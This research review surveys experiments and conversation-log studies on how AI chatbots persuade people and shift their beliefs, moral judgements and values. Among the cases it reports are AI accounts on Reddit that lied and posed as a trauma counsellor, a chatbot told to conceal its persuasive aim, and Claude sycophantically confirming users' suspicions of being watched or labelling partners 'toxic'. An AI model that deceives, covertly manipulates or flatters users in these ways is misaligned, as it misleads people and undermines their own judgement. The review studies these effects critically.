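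Campaign text messages resemble the experiments more closely. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure acceptance.

How many votes a chatbot can change depends heavily on how many people reply to it. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% of them, or 1,700, reply. If it changed the vote of one in ten of those who replied, as in Canada and Poland, it would win over 170 people. An advertisement that reached all 100,000 and changed 0.7% of votes would win over 700. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found an average effect of 0.7 points for campaign advertisements, though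 that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

AI campaigns may persuade voters for less money than traditional methods, even when the cost of reaching people is included. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that an AI campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. This would be an improvement but not a radical change. Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, thinks winning people's attention will remain the hard part.

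Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch takes seriously one field test in which researchers in Zurich had AI accounts argue with unsuspecting users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users. They lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch regards the test as more realistic than a laboratory experiment, since people who misuse AI would lie as well. But people post on that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

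Hackenburg and colleagues answer some of these doubts in their study of expert persuaders. Participants who were only trying to please the researchers or weren't paying attention would probably not show an effect months later. The AI's lead also held in nearly all 49 subgroups they examined. But they accept that people who would never sign up for such conversations may respond differently, and that how often people encounter AI arguments could matter more than how persuasive each one is.

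The argument about attention applies less to assistants than to campaigns, which have to interrupt people. ChatGPT's users open it themselves and usually want to read the answer, so a provider that wanted to influence them would already have their attention, though it wouldn't control the subject. The eight-week experiment is the best evidence on this situation, and it found very little influence in the case of one economic policy.

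Ordinary assistants also seldom try to persuade people to vote a particular way. Before the midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had users ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. When users named a priority and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. The center's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT did so in 34 of 616 answers after the election, when users asked whom they should have voted for. The low figures reflect the provider's choices, which it could change.

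### A short warning

A brief notice can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Just before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5. The model nearly always argued against their initial view.

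The warning reduced opinion change by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for, in addition to warning them, added no clear benefit. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so people don't seem to have dismissed everything the model wrote.

The conspiracy experiments seem to contradict this, because there the AI was just as effective when participants knew it would try to change their minds. But the warning, unlike what those participants were told, also said that the information might be selective. Political questions also usually have good arguments on both sides, so a reader who suspects that the model has left something out is often right. A reader with the same suspicion about a well-documented fact may find nothing missing.

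Participants read the warning once, immediately before a conversation in which it was true. Someone who saw it above every chat for eight weeks might soon stop reading it. The warning also describes an assistant told to persuade, and users might not think it applied to one that had learned to tell them what they like to hear.

### Attitudes towards chosen issues

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether people agree with a particular statement or prefer a particular candidate. Those are attitudes or beliefs, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

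The methods that worked suggest that the models changed people's beliefs about policies rather than their values. Facts worked best, and facts mostly change what people believe about a policy's consequences. Moral reframing worked less well. It appeals directly to values, but to ones people already hold, so it probably wouldn't change them either.

Other attitudes often did not change either. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist not involved in the election experiments, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. In Argyle's experiments, people who moved closer to their opponents on an issue did not consistently become more willing to see opposing views as reasonable.

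Researchers could look for a change in values by asking about subjects the conversation didn't cover. If an argument for lower tuition had made people care more about the welfare of strangers, they should also become more favourable to foreign aid, whereas their views on aid should not change if the argument had only affected their beliefs about tuition. A values questionnaire before the conversation and again some months later would test this more directly and show whether any change had lasted.

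## Experiments on moral judgements, values and unintended influence

In 2026 several research teams looked beyond policies and candidates, asking people about right and wrong or giving them a values questionnaire. Some used assistants that nobody had told to persuade. The two experiments that come closest to showing whether assistants change values seem to disagree. In one, a chatbot pushed young people's moral ratings up or down, and researchers could still detect the effects two weeks later. In the other, a neutral conversation about a dilemma changed people's value priorities, but the change had nearly vanished by the next task.

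### Pushing moral ratings up or down

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight descriptions of mildly bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again.

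For four of the descriptions, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. For the other four, it made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight descriptions again.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
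|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.735 to 1.576 immediately after the conversation and larger ones at the follow-up, and conclude that the influence grew. These figures come from analysing severity and leniency separately. For an overall index combining the two, they report effects of only 0.181 immediately after the conversation and 0.413 at the follow-up.

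None of these effect sizes is consistent with the other results. For example, severity ratings rose by 1.25 points with a reported effect size of 1.576, but an effect that large in 26 people would give a p-value far below the reported 0.001. The numbers would fit if 1.576 were the standard deviation of the changes, misreported as the effect size. Dividing 1.25 by 1.576 gives an effect size of 0.79, which matches the p-value, and the other figures work out in the same way.

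With this correction, the effect for severity was 0.79 immediately and 0.65 later, and the effect for leniency was about 0.6 both times. The effect on the overall index, recalculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.49 immediately and 0.31 two weeks later. The immediate effect is respectable, but there is no good evidence that it grew.

Another problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so some of the changes attributed to it could have happened anyway. Suppose someone's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is a 6, but they are in a bad mood and answer 8. Their next answer will probably be closer to 6 whatever the chatbot writes, an effect called regression to the mean.

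Teng and colleagues answer this by splitting the small-talk cases by whether their ratings started above or below 5. Neither set changed detectably during the five-minute conversation, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the small-talk ratings that had started high fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed where they were. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

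But if ratings fell in the small-talk cases and not in the discussed cases, the gap between them shrank. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare the total change in the discussed cases, from before the conversation to the follow-up, with the change in small-talk cases that started equally high or low. They don't report that comparison. The overall index can't replace it, because it counts any drift towards the middle as persuasion in the discussed cases, while upward and downward drifts cancel out in the small-talk cases.

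Small talk is also a weak control for judging what conversation adds. Five minutes of argument moved ratings more than five minutes of talk about pets, but a printed paragraph making the same points might have moved them just as much, as single messages did in Argyle and colleagues' political experiments.

The researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence. They base this on participants finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is indirect evidence, since a person can like a chatbot and still realise that it is arguing for something.

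The ratings concern particular cases, although the paper's title refers to "moral values". Many participants became stricter about one case and more lenient about another, which would be odd if the chatbot had changed a general value such as fairness. It more likely drew their attention to details of each case, such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under or a harm they had overlooked. The overall measure of how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers showed no effect after two weeks.

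### Arguing for a moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of regression to the mean by assigning the direction of influence at random. In its first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned about what would produce the most well-being overall. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

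The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate two leanings that a simple count of verdicts would mix up. In some dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, and in others it doesn't. If $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{bad}}$ are the shares of harmful acts that a person rejects in these two kinds of dilemma, the standard formulas for the outcome-based leaning $U$ and the rule-based leaning $D$ are

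$$U = p_{\text{bad}} - p_{\text{good}} \qquad D = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{1 - U}$$

Someone who rejects 90% of the acts that do no net good and 50% of the acts that do net good has a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of about 0.83. This person cares about outcomes but strongly dislikes causing harm.

Each assistant strengthened participants' leaning toward the theory it argued from and left their other leaning roughly unchanged. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based leaning and 0.98 in outcome-based leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for a study of persuasion, though each participant had 20 discussions with an assistant that always argued from the same theory.

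Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as deep internalisation, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their verdicts. Memory is a less complete explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which the shift in moral leanings carried over to how people evaluated social and political policies. The first experiment did not present either theory's arguments as plain text, so it does not show how much the conversation itself mattered.

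Further evidence suggests that people reverse moral judgements fairly readily. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used two famous dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill several people. After reading an AI model's counterargument, 32% of participants changed their minds about diverting the trolley towards one person, and 37% about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. The study had no group that read counterarguments from a human, which may have been just as persuasive.

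### A neutral conversation about someone else's dilemma

Rahman and colleagues used assistants that had no position to argue for. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on each of three dilemmas from Reddit. One was about a job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away from a family that depended on him.

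After each dilemma, participants rated how similar they were to 19 of the portraits in Schwartz's values questionnaire. The researchers used a different set of 19 each time, so nobody could repeat earlier answers from memory.

AI was used only for the second dilemma, which 150 participants discussed with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled from the three models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

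The main measure was the average rating of the personal values minus the average rating of the social ones. At the start, all four groups rated the social values higher on average. Compared with the readers, people who talked to ChatGPT moved 0.43 points towards the personal values (d = 0.51), people who talked to Claude moved 0.38 (d = 0.46), and people who talked to Gemini moved 0.31 (d = 0.37).

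Nearly all of this came from self-enhancement (achievement and power). After discussing a stranger's problem, participants described themselves as more ambitious, but their raw ratings for concern for others hardly changed.

Participants then spent about six minutes on the third dilemma without any AI. Afterwards, the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points. About a third of the narrowing happened because the readers had also moved towards personal focus. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error for these differences is roughly a quarter of a point, so a smaller shift could have persisted undetected.

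It is also unclear whether the shift faded because time passed or because the new dilemma brought other concerns to mind. If the new dilemma was the cause, the shift might have lasted longer in someone who kept thinking about the original one.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on their own slant. Earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put relatively more weight on personal achievement. The three models pushed people in almost the same direction, which is consistent with this explanation. But the conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading and demanded more active thought. Talking with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no group to test this.

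The advice participants gave contained words and ideas from their particular conversations, but neither how much they borrowed nor their opinion of the assistant explained how far their values moved. A user therefore couldn't detect this kind of influence by asking whether the assistant had seemed trustworthy or helpful.

Even a ten-minute shift in a user's priorities can matter if the user makes a decision during that time. A job-seeker who accepts an offer right after closing the chat has acted on temporary priorities and may live with the result for years.

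### Why one change lasted and the other faded

Teng and colleagues asked about the same named cases each time, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities. If a chatbot points out that the manager's relative needed the money, that reason is still relevant when the same manager comes up two weeks later. A conversation that merely makes career considerations more prominent gives the person no such reason, so its effect depends on what is on their mind, which soon changes.

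Lyu and colleagues found a lasting change in general moral leanings, which complicates this explanation. Their assistants, like Teng's, argued for one side, and their participants practised the same style of reasoning 20 times. Directed argument and repetition may therefore matter more than whether the question is specific or general. Both teams also reused the questions that people had discussed, which makes a lasting effect more likely, while Rahman and colleagues changed the dilemma and the portraits every time.

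Small samples make every part of this comparison uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference $d$ between two groups, researchers need about $16/d^2$ people in each. Detecting a lasting effect of 0.2 would therefore take about 400 people per group, eight times as many as Rahman and colleagues had. A study of that size could assign people to a neutral or a one-sided assistant and test them two weeks later on the discussed cases, on new cases and on a values questionnaire. It would show directly which of these differences was responsible.

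### A slant in ordinary answers

An assistant can also influence people while they are looking for facts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 demanding more teaching on ethnic minorities. Some read summaries based on Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher but didn't ask for any political slant. All the summaries were factually accurate.

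Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Those who read the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia (d = 0.14). Summaries that the researchers deliberately gave a liberal framing raised the average to 3.67, and conservative ones lowered it to 3.36.

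The default summaries had a small and fragile effect, which was statistically significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia is only one possible baseline, so the result shows that GPT-4o had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia, but not how far either was from neutral. Participants read a single text on each event and couldn't ask questions, so the experiment is closer to a test of an AI encyclopedia than of a conversation.

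*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo release about the study, quotes the view that such modest effects could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. That is plausible if the slant usually points the same way, but the effects could also level off once readers have absorbed the framing. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because no participant read more than two summaries.

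### Writing with a biased assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people who were writing down their own opinions. The study appeared in *Science Advances*, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Participants wrote a short essay while an AI model suggested continuations of about 24 words. Unlike Shu's default summaries, these suggestions had a bias that the researchers had chosen, so the influence was intended, though it went unnoticed.

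In the first experiment, the suggestions favoured standardised testing in schools. Writers who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote had less effect. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had already found a similar shift among 1,506 people writing about social media.

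The second experiment measured opinions on four topics weeks in advance. The assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's positions, and most considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

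Attitudes may have shifted because people infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust them to match it. But about 30% of the writers in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. They may have borrowed ideas from the suggestions without accepting them, or reading an argument while forming a sentence may have been enough. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

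### Why some warnings fail

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it just afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, as saying that "nothing helped". In Orchinik and Rand's study, however, a short notice roughly halved a persuasive chatbot's effect.

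Another successful trial suggests why the results differ. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this message cut the change in belief by 28%. It reduced persuasion more than a general note that models have biases which AI companies try to correct.

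People who received the strong warning wrote more and argued back more. In a conversation, a suspicious user can object and see how the assistant answers. Someone writing an essay has nobody to argue with and sees the suggestion as a possible end to their own sentence, so they are probably thinking about whether it sounds right rather than whether somebody is trying to influence them.

The content of the warning may also matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people which way the model leaned and gave them a political reason to resist it. Orchinik and Rand's notice explained that a model might present only one side, so readers had an idea of what to look for. Knowing only that an assistant is biased doesn't help people much in deciding which of its sentences to distrust.

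Chance could also explain part of the difference. If the 1,097 people in the second writing experiment were divided equally into four groups, each group had about 270. If their answers had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.17 points before any adjustment for earlier opinions. A warning that removed 28% of a half-point shift would make a difference of 0.14 points, which the researchers could easily have missed, though they would have been more likely to notice a reduction by half.

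Warnings that make people suspicious of one-sided arguments can also make them suspicious of good ones. The consensus among economists contradicted the beliefs of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, so those who best resisted persuasion also learned the least.

### Comparing assistants with public deliberation

To judge whether influence is good or bad, researchers need a standard for how opinions ought to change. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, took theirs from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions on a set of issues, then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then give their opinions again.

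Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four earlier American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the regulation of chatbots. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 people each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners and gave them no position to defend.

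The conversations tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction as the deliberative poll had. This pattern appeared for the American political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

Agreement with the polls on average still allows considerable disagreement on individual proposals. Also, half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, a subject in which the companies that make them have their own interests.

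In the polls, participants' views moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After conversations with the models, views were slightly more spread out than before, though not clearly more than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties hadn't changed.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll meet fellow citizens who disagree with them, whereas an assistant can only describe those citizens' arguments.

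### Improvement or distortion?

People sometimes change their values and are glad they did. Values can't be checked for accuracy as factual beliefs can, so researchers usually distinguish improvement from distortion by how the change came about or by what the person thinks of it.

In their criteria for *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues rely partly on the user's own view. They count a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflected on the assistant's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. They also exclude cases where the assistant helps someone recognise a value they already held. By these criteria, a job-seeker who realises during a chat that the relationship matters more than they had admitted has clarified their values.

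People have difficulty judging whether a change in their own views is an improvement, because they make that judgement after their views have changed. Lyu and colleagues' experiment randomly assigned participants to a rule-based or an outcome-based assistant, and the two groups' views moved in different directions. People in both groups could sincerely have felt that they had thought things through and reached a better view, but they can't all have been right.

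Chance arguably plays a large part in everyone's moral education, and people don't usually disown their convictions because a different teacher or book would have led them elsewhere. But a student normally knows that a teacher has opinions and can seek out other views. An assistant that presents one moral theory as common sense in 20 conversations gives its user less reason to look for an alternative.

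Franklin and colleagues propose that people have preferences about how their preferences should change, which is a reason to judge influence by its process. Most people would accept learning and deliberate self-improvement but reject hidden influence because it interferes with their autonomy. Teng and colleagues' chatbot fails this test whichever way it pushed users' judgements. It was instructed to act as a neutral dialogue coach and never reveal its aim, so even someone who wanted to become more lenient could object to being changed this way.

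The shift that Rahman and colleagues found is harder to classify. The assistants had no hidden aim, and nobody had chosen the direction of the shift. Users couldn't have agreed to the influence, because nobody knew about it. Once a provider learns from research that its assistant makes people put more weight on achievement, it can tell users or try to correct the effect. If it does neither, the influence becomes less innocent.

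An advantage of Hewitt and colleagues' approach is that people only have to agree that deliberative polling is a fair way to form opinions, even if they disagree about which opinions are best. They acknowledge that experts still have to choose the briefing materials, that the method comes from a Western liberal tradition, and that an assistant could sometimes inform people better than a poll does, so they don't recommend training models to match the polls. Their standard also can't be applied to private choices, since no random sample of citizens has deliberated about whether a particular person should leave their partner.

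*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates two problems that these approaches tend to treat as one. When a person's preferences change because they learn more or think harder, an assistant can try to serve what the person would want after proper reflection. But sometimes the person's informed preferences themselves change, so the earlier and later versions of the person would disagree even with more information. Developers then still have to decide which kinds of change are legitimate.

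Researchers could make some progress by testing whether a change survives scrutiny. Two weeks later, they could tell Lyu and colleagues' participants that the assistant had been assigned a theory to argue from, and then let them discuss the dilemmas with the assistant that took the other side. If people kept their new leanings after hearing both, they could fairly claim to have made up their own minds. If most of them switched again, the original change probably reflected which assistant they had talked to last.

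## What records of real conversations show

In an experiment, researchers choose the topic and often the assistant's behaviour. Records of real conversations show what people ask when nobody has set them a task, and what assistants reply. They don't show what the same people would have thought without the assistant, so they are better evidence of how often people are exposed to influence than of how it affects them.

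According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of some 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About a quarter of these conversations were about health, another quarter about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

### Three kinds of potential distortion

In the most detailed study of influence in such records, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations of little relevance, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233. Models also grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could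 study patterns without reading what users had written.

A single conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really the user's own, or to actions that conflict with the user's values. They point out that a visit to the doctor has similar potential, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether the visit causes harm depends on what the doctor does.

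Opus rated each kind of potential on four levels.

| Level | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude corrects a misunderstanding | Claude helps the user work out what matters to them | Claude helps clarify goals and the user decides |
| Mild | Claude lets a wrong statistic pass | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | "Should I send this now?" |
| Moderate | Claude validates a questionable belief | "Tell me if I'm a good person" | The user often asks what to do about significant decisions |
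| Severe | Claude confirms a supposed government plot | "I only trust your ethical guidance" | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The levels for value judgements and actions depend heavily on what the user does, so someone who keeps asking Claude for moral verdicts can receive a high rating even if a good friend would have given the same sensible verdicts.

Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't distortions themselves but might make them more likely:

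- **Vulnerability:** the user is in a crisis or badly isolated. About 1 in 300 conversations showed this at the severe level.
- **Attachment:** the user treats Claude as a romantic partner or says they don't know who they are without it (1 in 1,200).
- **Reliance and dependency:** the user says they can't get through the day without it (1 in 2,500).
- **Authority projection:** the user submits to Claude's judgement, in some cases calling it "Master" (1 in 3,900).

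Conversations that scored higher on these factors generally had more potential for distortion. This link partly follows from the definitions, since a person who can't get through the day without Claude will probably ask it to make decisions. The same model also rated both the factors and the potential for distortion from the same text, which may have made the link look stronger.

### How common it is

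Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind.

Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the low overall rates partly reflect how many people use Claude to write code. An assistant that behaved the same way but had fewer programmers among its users would have a higher overall rate.

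Sharma and colleagues work out what a rare problem could amount to at scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, so an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000$$

such conversations daily. The same sum gives about 48,000 for value judgements and 17,000 for actions. These are numbers of conversations, not people, and one person in a bad way may account for several. The sum also assumes that Claude's rate holds for the other assistant, which the researchers themselves doubt, because models behave differently and attract different users.

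Errors in the ratings could change these figures a good deal. When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with a human's on 50 conversations, the two sets of ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable agreement on a subjective question, but it isn't precise enough to establish the rate of something so rare. The 1 in 1,300 figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 cases, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate. The process also missed some cases. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings put at moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say that their rates are not high-precision estimates, and the figures support little more than the conclusion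 that severe cases are "rare, but not vanishingly rare".

### Asking for a verdict

In the summaries of these conversations, users ask Claude "am I wrong?", "does he love me?" or "what should I do?", and usually accept the answer. The summaries rarely show Claude pushing a position on a reluctant user. In its account of the research, Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it.

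The three kinds of distortion develop differently. When users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, Claude usually validated them sycophantically, and most of these conversations escalated. For example, a user would voice a suspicion about being watched, Claude would reply "CONFIRMED", and the user would build further suspicions on that reply. Claude seldom invented facts. The conversations were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which neither Claude nor the user could know.

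The conversations were steadier where value judgements were at risk. Claude most often judged someone's character, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on one side's account, or told the user what to do about the relationship. Some replies assigned percentages of blame for a quarrel. Where actions were at risk, Claude mostly wrote complete scripts, including messages to a love interest with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

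Here, unlike in directed persuasion, the user asks a question and wants it settled. If the job-seeker from the earlier example asks whether a partner who won't move is being selfish, and Claude says yes, that judgement may determine what happens next, even though nobody tried to persuade anyone.

### Why no changed values turned up

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. These users said things like "you've opened my eyes" about a conspiracy theory, and some later ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, or about 270. Typically, the user regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, sometimes saying "it wasn't me".

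The study found no cases of distorted value judgements, although about 7,900 conversations had moderate or severe potential for them. This is weak evidence that users' values were unaffected, because a transcript would be very unlikely to reveal such a case.

Distorted value judgements are harder to recognise in a conversation's text than false beliefs or regretted messages. A false belief can be compared with the facts. If a user becomes convinced that intelligence agencies are behind a technical glitch, a reader can see the error even if the user can't. The consequences of a regretted message may bring the user back to the same chat to complain. To recognise a distorted value judgement, a reader would have to know what the person valued beforehand, which is seldom in the text. The person would also have to notice the change, object to it and say so in the same conversation. Someone whose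 priorities had shifted would probably judge the shift by the new priorities and see nothing to regret.

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, if Claude had changed the user's value judgements in one in ten of those 7,900 conversations, and one in 1,000 of those users wrote before the conversation ended that they had been talked out of what they cared about, the expected number of visible cases would be 0.8. A researcher would quite often find none.

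The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. The job-seeker might write "you're right, I need to put myself first" because Claude displaced what they care about, or because it helped them admit something they had felt for years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper written mostly at Google, makes the general point that a psychological state can be present even if the user never voices it.

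Despite the finding of no cases, Sharma and colleagues' classifier must have flagged some in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, because they report below-average ratings where it detected that value judgements had actually been distorted. Those flags are weak evidence that anybody's values changed, because the researchers had found no clear examples with which to check the classifier while developing it.

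### The values in the replies

A transcript does at least record which values the assistant expressed. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) catalogued the values that Claude expressed during one week in February 2025. They began with 700,000 conversations, kept the 308,210 whose answers depended more on interpretation than on fact, and had a Claude model list the considerations that seemed to guide each reply.

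The resulting list of 3,307 values is much broader than Schwartz's ten. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which are mostly standards for doing a job well and are unlikely to change anyone's outlook on life. The values tied to particular subjects matter more here. When people asked for relationship advice, Claude disproportionately stressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Most people would endorse both, but an adviser who regularly brings up boundaries frames a quarrel differently from one who brings up loyalty or patience.

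Claude supported the values users expressed in about 43% of the conversations, redirected users towards another perspective in 6.6%, and resisted their values in 5.4%, mostly when they wanted something harmful. Huang and colleagues also counted how often Claude and the user expressed the same value, which they call mirroring. This happened in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, 15.3% of those where Claude redirected the user, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted.

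Mirroring could mean that Claude echoes its users, which would tend to keep their values as they are, or that users pick up values from Claude. The method didn't record which side expressed a value first. Huang and colleagues generally assume that the user leads, since the user speaks first and Claude is there to help. Some matches probably involve no influence at all. If someone asks for help making a report clearer, "clarity" will appear on both sides because of the task.

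Later data from Anthropic give a better idea of how often Claude simply goes along with people. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of personal-guidance conversations from spring 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up an eighth of the guidance conversations, but these percentages imply that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

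Users also pushed back against Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Part of this gap may arise because people argue more about subjects on which Claude is sycophantic anyway. Still, a user who rejects the first answer and gets a more agreeable second one has influenced the assistant more than it has influenced them, and leaves with their original view and what seems like independent support for it. Anthropic used these patterns to build training examples. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when researchers had it continue relationship conversations that had already gone wrong, though other changes between the models may have contributed.

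### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues also examined about 560,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of all ratings, 79.8% were positive. The positive share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. This evidence from a real product supports the claim that training on approval can favour replies that weaken a person's own judgement.

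Timing weakens the comparison. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common as the overall share of positive ratings rose from about 76% to 84%, so they came disproportionately from months when users were rating conversations more highly in general. If they were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, this would raise their expected share of positive ratings by about one percentage point even if users were indifferent to the potential for distortion. The researchers also did not know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

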